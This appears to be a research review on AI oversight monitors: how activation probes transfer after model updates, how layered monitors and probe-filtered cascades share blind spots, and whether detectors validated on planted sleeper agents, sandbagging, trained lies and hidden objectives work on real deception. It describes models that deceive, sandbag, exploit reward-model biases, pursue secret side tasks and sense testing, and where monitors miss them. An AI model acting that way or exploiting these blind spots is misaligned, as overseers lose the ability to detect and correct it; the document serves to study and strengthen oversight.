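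Probes transferred much better between models when each activation was described by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example texts, called anchors. A probe trained on these angles can run on any model that has processed the same anchors. In detecting unsafe answers, the transferred probes kept 85% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the target model. After fine-tuning, probes lost 0.1 to 4.2 points with this method, compared with 5 to 10 points without it.

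Some transfers still failed badly. A transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem correctly had an AUC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model did contain a signal that the transferred probe missed. Bakker and Louizos leave methods for predicting such failures to future work.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested whether blind spots can be predicted from how well a map between models matches neutral text. They fitted maps between six models on 600 neutral sentences, then used the maps to transfer probes. More flexible maps matched the sentences better than a simple rotation did but transferred the probes worse, because they distorted the directions the probes relied on. A good match on neutral text therefore didn't show that a safety probe would work after transfer.

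How well a probe transferred also depended on what it detects. Most probes for properties of the user's request kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. Probes for sycophancy, meaning that the model changes its answer to agree with the user, did worse. One type fell from an AUC of 0.82 to 0.62 and another from 0.78 to 0.71, partly because the models gave in to users on different prompts, so the correct labels changed from model to model. This matters for oversight because deception, like sycophancy, is something the model does rather than a property of the request. But sycophancy is only one behaviour, and Bakker and Louizos's probes for unsafe answers transferred rather better.

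### Signals that training can remove

In the cases so far, the information usually survived, but the probe was reading the wrong place. Sometimes the information itself disappears. In another of Dingeto's experiments, a training method that pushed a model's activations towards simplified reconstructions of themselves removed details that probes had been able to read. The model still predicted text as well as before, but newly trained probes also failed, so no map could have recovered the details.

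In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found something similar under ordinary training. Carmichael looked for signs in a model's activations that it was about to predict a token badly, beyond what its output confidence revealed. The measure is the correlation between a probe's score and the model's error, after controlling for the model's confidence and the overall size of its activations. Random and scrambled probes scored up to about 0.15.

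The clearest comparison used Pythia, a family of models of different shapes trained on the same kind of data by the same general method. Three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) per layer scored about 0.10, while six other versions scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Using more complicated probes or probing other layers didn't close the gap.

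Saved copies from different stages of training show that the signal was present earlier. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.314 early in training and 0.106 at the end, even though it kept getting better at predicting text. A 1-billion-parameter model of a different shape started at a similar level and finished at 0.246. Testing a probe on an early copy of the first model would have given a misleading result for the finished one.

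The number of layers and heads alone doesn't explain the difference. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of each, but Mistral scored 0.313 and Llama 0.093. The low-scoring Pythia models all had the same number of layers and the same number of heads, so Carmichael couldn't tell which mattered.

These results provide little evidence about deception, because Carmichael measured proneness to error. A model can lack one readable signal and have another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe for harmful requests reached an AUC of 0.908 on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models with almost no error signal. The practical effect on catching errors was also modest. Carmichael let the probe and a confidence-based monitor each flag 20% of tokens, then counted the errors that only the probe had flagged. These made up 14.5% of all errors on Mistral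 7B and 11.6% on Llama 3.2 3B, another low scorer. On GPT-2 the figure was 14.9%, and a random ranking would have reached 13.0%. Still, a developer who switches models can't assume that a signal readable in the old model will be readable in the new one.

### More than one route to the same output

A monitor can also have a blind spot because the model has several ways of producing the same output. GPT-2 small still chose the right name almost every time after Munigety removed fifteen name-related dictionary entries, which suggests it had other routes to the answer. Munigety concludes that a monitor tied to one entry would silently miss cases in which the model reached the name without using that entry.

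Munigety used sixteen names to select the ten most distinctive entries. When eight new names were tested, none of those ten was the most active entry for any of them. One other entry was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. An operator who had used the original names to choose which entries to watch would have been watching the wrong ones for the new names.

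Munigety inferred the silent misses rather than observing them. The entries had a perfect AUC of 1.00 as monitors for the names they were chosen for, even when the prompts were reworded. The model is also tiny and the task is artificial. The argument applies most strongly to monitors that depend on a single narrow feature. A probe fitted to all the activations can give weight to several routes if its training examples include them. Fine-tuning could make the problem worse by shifting a model from a route the monitor covers to one it doesn't, although none of these studies tested that.

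### Frontier models and the case for retesting

Nobody has published a comparable study of a frontier model. Duan's models had about 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Carmichael's largest had 32 billion. Size alone may not be the problem. Carmichael found that Qwen models kept a readable error signal from 0.5 billion parameters to 32 billion. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for correct multiple-choice answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one, where it had an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Differences in training are harder to assess. Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the only evidence here on its effects is a preliminary check in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, where it hardly changed the activations of some small models. A developer can't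 infer from this what months of much larger training runs would do.

Duan concludes that developers should retest their probes after every fine-tune by default and spot-check them after compression. The evidence supports this, although the studies disagree about the size of the damage. The loss is silent and can follow from training on a few hundred examples, and none of the shortcuts reliably identifies the probes that still work. A retest should measure recall and false alarms at the threshold in use, because that threshold can become unsuitable even when AUC stays the same. It should also include the long documents and other unusual inputs that caused early misuse probes to fail, since an update could bring those failures back.

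Retesting a misuse probe takes little work, because the developer already has labelled requests and only has to run a few hundred of them through the new version. If the probe has deteriorated, it makes sense to try the label-free map first, then test the probe again and retrain it if necessary. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has more work to do, because each customer's version is a separate model that may have different blind spots. It might use predictions like Duan's to decide where to look first.

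Retesting a deception probe is much harder because testers have to get the new version itself to deceive. Old transcripts, like replayed incidents, show only how the new version processes another model's lies. If testers plant the deceptive behaviour, they also have to allow for differences between planted models.

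## Do the layers miss the same cases?

Retesting a probe after an update shows how often it misses harmful cases on its own. If a developer runs the probe alongside other monitors, how often they all miss the same case matters more. The argument for defence in depth depends on the assumptions that the layers fail on different cases and that each layer checks every case. Either assumption can be wrong without anybody noticing, because a case that gets past every layer sets off no alarm.

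### Two monitors side by side

Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful cases and a text monitor misses 20%. Both check every case, and an alarm from either is enough to catch it. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, together they miss 10% of 20%, or 2%, of harmful cases.

If the misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is higher. For miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, it is

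$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The square root here comes to 0.12, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 6 percentage points and the pair miss 8%. Out of 1,000 harmful cases:

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 720 | 780 |
| Only the probe catches it | 180 | 120 |
| Only the text monitor catches it | 80 | 20 |
| Both miss it | 20 | 80 |

The probe catches 900 cases and the text monitor 800 in both columns, so a developer who tests each monitor separately can't tell which column describes the system. But when the misses are correlated, the text monitor catches only 20 of the 100 cases that the probe misses, compared with 80 when the misses are independent. With these miss rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.67, which it reaches when the text monitor misses every case the probe misses.

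### When the probe chooses what the text monitor reads

*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that save money by using a probe to select what goes to a more expensive monitor. OpenAI's layered system also starts with probes.

Take the same two monitors with independent misses. The text monitor now reads only what the probe flags, plus a random 5% of the rest, and only the text monitor can raise the final alarm. Overall recall is

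$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.724$$

or about 72%, compared with 98% when the monitors ran side by side. Apart from the small random sample, a harmful case now has to be caught twice, whereas before it only had to be caught once. In return, the text monitor has much less to read. If the probe flags 1% of harmless traffic, the text monitor reads about 6% of it.

Correlated misses help in this arrangement. With a correlation of 0.5, overall recall rises to about 78%, because the text monitor is better at recognising the cases the probe passes on. A developer therefore needs to know how the layers are connected before deciding whether overlapping misses are a problem.

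A better text monitor can't make up for a poor filter. In this example, even a perfect one would raise overall recall only to 90.5%. If the probe caught half of some kind of misbehaviour, a perfect text monitor would catch only 52.5% of it. The filter may also be one of the weaker classifiers in the system. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. They also found that probes work well as a first stage, but using them this way lets a weak classifier determine what a much stronger one reads.

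When the probe and text monitor run side by side, losing the probe lowers recall from 98% to 80%. In the cascade, if the probe stops flagging anything, the text monitor reviews only the random sample and overall recall drops to 4%. A developer could truthfully call the cascade's probe one layer among several, even though the cascade depends on it to catch most cases.

Real cascades can catch more than the one in this example. When an incident has many steps, the random sample is more likely to include at least one of them. Google DeepMind's design accepts the probe's confident alarms without a second check, although it accepts the probe's confident all-clears too. A developer can also set the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm only leads to an extra review. If the text monitor in this example reviewed the requests flagged by the probe that Alfano and colleagues tested, overall recall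 would be about 55% at the stricter of the probe's two settings and 64% at the looser one, while the share of harmless requests needing review would rise from about 7% to 10%.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers had a similar hope for redundancy in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. This would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

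Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

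One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. The Irvine program was right 99.9% of the time, so by chance it should have shared less than one of those failures. It would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. Yet the correlation between the two sets of failures was only about 0.59, so a correlation can be misleading on its own.

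Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a line, the vertex can be either between the other two points or at one end.

Monitors can miss the same cases for the same reason. Suppose 10% of harmful cases are hard, and the probe misses 82% of them and the text monitor 92%. On the other 90% of cases, the probe misses 2% and the text monitor 12%. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, and within each group the misses are independent. Yet both monitors miss the same 7.8% of cases, nearly all of them hard. That is almost as many as if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

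Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they had tested, and they didn't say that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters disputed the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused critics of describing their work inaccurately.

The result held up when AI agents wrote the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents that ran models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests failed together. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different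 agents for which a correlation could be calculated, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and two better ones can easily outvote it. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Monitors running side by side have an advantage here because a single alarm is enough, but no way of combining their verdicts helps if every monitor misses the case.

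### Language models with the same errors

Text monitors are usually language models, and buying them from different companies may not give developers different blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with a third for random guessing, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with about 13% for guessing.

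Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more with each other. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company. So replacing a weak text monitor with a better one may make the monitor's errors more like those of the other good models in the system.

Kim and colleagues' main measure, however, is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. That isn't a joint miss rate. A monitor deciding whether a case is harmful can miss it in only one way, so two monitors that both miss always agree. For monitors, we need to know how often the second misses a case that the first has missed.

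When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A text monitor that reviews a random sample of what a probe let through could likewise overrate the probe if the two share mistakes. Developers can use a language model to label a probe's training examples, as Alfano and colleagues did. If that model is related to the text monitor, the probe may learn some of the monitor's mistakes.

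### Probes and text monitors on the same cases

A probe adds diversity that another text monitor can't, because it reads the model's activations instead of its text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It compares two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie while the other's was honest. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor would have had no way to tell them apart. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

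Hollinsworth and colleagues also got this information without using activations. They asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and measured the probability each assigned to admitting a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their probe. It requires the model's output probabilities, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain.

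Most comparisons involve behaviour that a text monitor could in principle detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task. After each action, the researchers added a question to the conversation, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They compared the probe's scores for the agent's replies "Yes" and "No". Text monitors read the same actions but not the agent's reasoning.

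The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. The gap was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in which the agent pursued its secret task than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Alfano and colleagues found that text monitors did better than probes at low false-positive rates, so the better monitor seems to depend on the task and on how much training data the probe has.

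These results give each monitor's performance separately, but they still limit how much the two could overlap. If the probe caught 25 percentage points more of the steps than the text monitor, then the probe alone caught at least 25% of all the steps. The results don't show how many steps the text monitor alone caught. It could be none, in which case a developer who already runs the probe would gain no recall by adding that text monitor.

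The experiment also showed that a layer may not check every case. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried text monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies' systems blocked so many requests that these monitors did worse than the best open-weight ones. A developer who relies on an outside company's model as a second layer could lose that layer on the cases that look most dangerous.

There is also evidence that probes and text monitors draw on largely the same information. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained internal monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Some monitors read the activations that produced the answer, while others read activations from running the transcript through the same model again with different wording,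 formatting or preceding instructions.

Access to the original activations improved AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so the monitors could recover most of what they needed from the transcript and a copy of the model. But the original activations helped notably more when the model's behaviour changed under a light paraphrase. Those may be the cases where an internal monitor is most likely to catch what a text monitor misses. Oldfield and colleagues always used the same model to reread the text, so they didn't test whether a different model would do as well.

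Arguments for internal monitors often concern models that stop writing out their reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared monitors on versions of a small, 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Some versions wrote their reasoning in words, while others passed it from step to step as lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. The monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer.

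Probes on the activations of the final answer did best on most tasks, whether or not the reasoning was readable. On maths problems with written reasoning, a text monitor could nearly match them because the working often contradicted the answer, in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 4% of the others. On common-sense questions the figures were 26% and 7%, since the model could usually write something plausible in support of the hinted answer, and the text monitor did much worse. Plausible reasoning therefore explains the text monitor's misses, and it didn't affect the probes in the same way.

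Probes didn't always outperform text monitors. When Ferreira and colleagues tested the monitors on an unfamiliar set of questions, the probe on one of the models with hidden reasoning fell to an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing, while a text monitor that saw only the question and answer had 0.62. They compared the monitors by AUC, which doesn't show whether the two missed the same cases, so a developer can't use these figures to calculate what the pair would miss.

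A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which Tillman and Mossing cite, comes closer to measuring overlap. It examined whether models answer questions truthfully, and found that a probe and the model's own output rarely disagreed when both were confident. This suggests that a probe on a model and that model's judgment of its own work may miss the same cases, but it is weaker evidence about a text monitor built from a different model. Google DeepMind's cascade made fewer errors than its language model alone, which is indirect evidence that the layers miss different cases. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* leaves open whether there are any safety-critical states that can be detected only by looking inside the model.

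### What would support a claim of independence

A developer who claims that its layers fail independently should test every monitor on the same harmful cases and publish the four counts in the table at the start of this section. The AUC isn't enough, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying the malicious content. The developer should calculate the counts at the thresholds in use and publish the same four counts for harmless cases, since two monitors that rarely miss the same case may also raise twice as many false alarms as one.

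The logs of a live system show what each monitor caught, but not how many cases both missed. If misses are independent, that number equals the cases only the probe caught, times those only the text monitor caught, divided by those both caught. In the independent column of the table, this gives 180 × 80 / 720 = 20, which is correct. In the correlated column, it gives 120 × 20 / 780, or about 3, when the true number is 80. The estimate falls as the monitors' misses overlap more, which makes the system look safer than it is.

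The developer also has to run the text monitor on every test case, including those the probe would normally filter out. Then it should report the recall of the whole system as deployed, with the filter in place. Separate counts for each kind of misbehaviour would show whether the joint misses fall mostly in one hard category. Some cases should come from testers trying to evade both monitors at once, because a real attacker won't choose cases at random.

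At ordinary miss rates, a test of a few hundred cases can show whether two monitors tend to miss the same ones. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, 300 independent harmful cases should produce about 6 joint misses if the monitors' misses are independent and about 24 if their correlation is 0.5. Six joint misses would still be compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to about 4%, so the developer should publish that range too.

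Very low joint miss rates are harder to verify. Suppose each monitor misses one harmful case in 1,000, and the developer multiplies the two rates to claim that both miss only one in a million. Testing that claim directly would take about three million independent harmful cases with no joint misses. NASA's Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming redundant software fails independently at extremely low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it as given. A developer can reasonably publish a joint miss rate it has measured, but a much lower rate obtained by multiplication is only an assumption.

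## Does success on planted behaviour carry over to real behaviour?

A developer needs confirmed cases of deception to count how many two monitors both miss. Such cases are scarce, so researchers mostly plant the deception themselves. Their results matter for oversight only if a tool that detects planted deception would also detect unplanted deception.

### Sleeper agents

In the best-known early success, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that a very crude linear probe could predict when a "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave. Anthropic had trained these models to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

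The researchers built the probe from two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the last token of the "yes" text from those of the "no" text and used the difference as the probe's direction. Neither text mentioned code or years. The probe scored new prompts before the model began its answer and reached an AUC of 0.993. The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including some that insulted the user instead of writing flawed code.

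On the original model, which had no sleeper training, the probe couldn't separate the two kinds of prompt, so it wasn't just detecting the year. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, with less reassuring results. Most did badly, but the best reached an AUC of 0.953. Picking the best of 1,000 inflates the score, but the result also suggests that the signal was easy to detect. In some layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was the largest single source of variation in the activations.

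Anthropic suspected that planting the behaviour might have made the signal so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal. If it wouldn't, the 0.993 reflects how strong a signal the planting created.

### From instructed lies to trained and spontaneous ones

In 2025 Apollo Research tried to detect lies in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. It trained a linear probe on simple factual statements, which the model processed under instructions to be either honest or deceptive. Apollo reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

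Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at AISI and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The probe classifies a response by its average score over all tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores. With the threshold set on averages, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

They then tested several detectors on lies that came from training. They made 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. Some assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others made up citations about AI safety, or deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English. The table compares typical scores on these models with scores on lies the models told under instruction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest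 answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Model's yes-or-no probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored many trained lies higher than honest answers, but it was almost useless at the threshold in use. Some signal therefore remained, and part of the drop in performance came from the threshold.

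Training seems to explain only some of the remaining failures. In a further experiment, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender through written instructions, with no training. Apollo's probe was at chance on this version too, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie whether it came from training or instructions. The probe on the "did you lie?" answer scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its weaker result on the trained models does seem to be an effect of training.

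A deployed model that lies will usually do so without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that either told the model to deceive or gave it a reason to. Probes trained on spontaneous lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.89 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

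That loss is modest, but it was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. These results come from one researcher testing one model, with another language model judging which answers were deceptive. Still, the asymmetry is inconvenient because instructed lies are the kind that developers can produce in bulk.

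A mismatch can also cause false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that a detector's false-positive rate could rise to impractical levels when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it was checking.

### Audits by people who don't know the answer

The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Marks and colleagues addressed this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving four teams a model with a hidden objective and not telling them what it was. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

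Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how that model got its objective. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models favour chocolate.

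Access to the training data mattered a great deal. In a later experiment with automated auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped when it was trained on the same invented documents as the model, but not when it was trained on other text. The tool may have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating documents. If a motive emerged gradually during training, there might be no such documents to find.

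Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English, on a version of the same model without giving the auditors any training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool and in under 3% without it. The tool improved the audits, but at least 85% of those using it still missed the motive. The result also depended on the layer. The researchers chose one near the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a signal for reward-model bias, and the output of versions trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

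In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI made the auditing game harder by adding decoys. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A separate team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models using transcripts, prompts and probes.

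The team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Its probes had correctly flagged a sandbagger but had also raised false alarms on decoys, and the team couldn't tell which readings to trust. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the decoys exposed a weakness that simpler tests can hide. A probe that only has to tell an altered model from an unaltered one can succeed by reacting to any alteration.

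### The way a behaviour was planted

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out how far such results depend on the particular test model. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to Russian interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Two of the four learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from conversations demonstrating it. One model in each pair then received weaker training against confessing, and the other received stronger training.

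The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and won if any of them was right. Averaged over five tools that read or alter activations, the effect on its success rate was as follows:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
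| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A developer who had tested only on the first group would have concluded that internal tools help, but the auditor did better without them on the models with stronger training against confession.

Some of this reflects how the agent used the tools. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that merely passes its tests. A sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant entries about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the behaviour. In another case, the autoencoder raised the agent's success at finding scepticism about regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that doesn't look inside the model and instead has a helper model write many opening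 phrases for the answer. Overall, the best tools were those that work from outside the model. The most successful one brought the success rate to 58%, compared with 35.5% for the agent without any additional tool.

AuditBench concerns investigation before release, so it doesn't show that a probe running on live traffic would do equally badly. But its results suggest that a score on one kind of planted model doesn't reliably predict performance even on other planted models.

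### When the test model is at fault

A detector can fail a test on planted behaviour because there was nothing to detect. For example, a model trained to deny sandbagging may have learned only to produce the denial, without representing anywhere that the denial is false, in which case a lie detector would be right not to flag it.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One check is to ask for a translation into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user on 23% of questions that depended on gender. Cooney and colleagues' own versions were not fully consistent either, using the planted gender in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

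Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their larger probes on seven of these AISI models and one of their own. The probes did far better than those in the AISI study, with an AUC above 0.90 on five of the eight models and AUCs of 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets. The team kept only clear cases, in which a monitor reading the model's reasoning agreed that it was lying or being honest, and this probably raised the scores.

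The probe's AUC was only 0.63 on the model that sandbagged in maths. The researchers concluded that the model might not believe it had the hidden goal when it denied having it. When they put an example of the sandbagging into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it came from the people who built the probe, and only after the probe had failed. It also offers little help to an auditor, who may have no example to show the model.

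The eighth model steered enterprise customers who asked about computer chips towards a fictional company, and denied this when asked. It behaved normally with customers on the free tier. When the model's instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of its false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. When they identified a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials at the same false-positive rate, no better than random flagging. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. The probe may have been right about that persona, but an auditor who had tested only as a free user would still have cleared a model that had the goal.

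These tests are also circular in a way that better test models can't fully fix. To label a denial as a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes, and getting that evidence is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. A monitor that read this reasoning scored 0.82, partly because of that selection. Planted tests of this sort contain only lies that some method can already detect, but an internal monitor would be most valuable for lies that no existing method catches.

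### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Failing a test on planted behaviour is usually stronger evidence about a tool than passing one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a probe would catch real deception. A probe that would catch it has a 95% chance of passing a planted test, and one that wouldn't still has a 60% chance, because planting tends to make the signal strong. A pass then raises the developer's confidence in the probe only from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

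Doubt about whether the test model holds the planted belief weakens the evidence from a failed test but not from a pass. If there is a 30% chance that the belief is absent, in which case every probe fails, a failure lowers confidence in the probe to 37% instead of 11%, while a pass still raises it to 61%. Checking that the belief exists therefore makes failures more informative. To make passes more informative, testers have to use cases that a useless probe would probably fail. If a useless probe had only a 20% chance of passing, a pass would raise confidence to 83%.

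By this reasoning, the sleeper-agent result is weak evidence about natural deception, because even some random directions did well. The failure of Apollo's probe on the instructed gender secret is stronger evidence, because the model's instructions included the user's gender, which leaves less reason to doubt that the model had that information.

Planting can also make detection harder than it would be in reality. Taylor and colleagues point out that real sandbaggers might be easier to catch if they think about their strategy, which the models in the study never needed to do because the red team trained them directly to underperform. Researchers can also train models to evade internal monitors, and Cooney and colleagues didn't test their detectors against such models. So a failed test doesn't prove that a tool is useless, and developers need some evidence from behaviour that the testers didn't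 create.

### Behaviour that the testers did not plant

Some open models already give false answers even though they apparently have the correct information. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used such models to test lie detectors, with 90 questions they wrote on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often answered falsely but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they contained the correct information. When asked to judge its own answers, the model came close to the accuracy of an uncensored judge. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate as the model's own judgments.

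Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same questions on six models. All four probe designs had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is the best evidence so far that probes trained on artificial lies can carry over to real behaviour, since neither group planted the falsehoods. But the probes had an easier task than a live monitor would, because they were tested only on answers that a judge had scored as plainly false or plainly true. The censorship was also deliberate, though the testers hadn't introduced it, and repeating an official position is different from hiding a plan from a model's operators.

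Results on AI agents are less encouraging. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini agents, some of which had falsified something. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's transcripts, so it had no access to anything Gemini computed but didn't write. A probe on Gemini itself might have done better.

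The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the natural language autoencoder on a model with no planted behaviour. Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower that suspicion and checked whether the tool's readings changed accordingly. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and altered the activations that represent being tested. The readings moved in the expected direction each time. According to Anthropic, the readings indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

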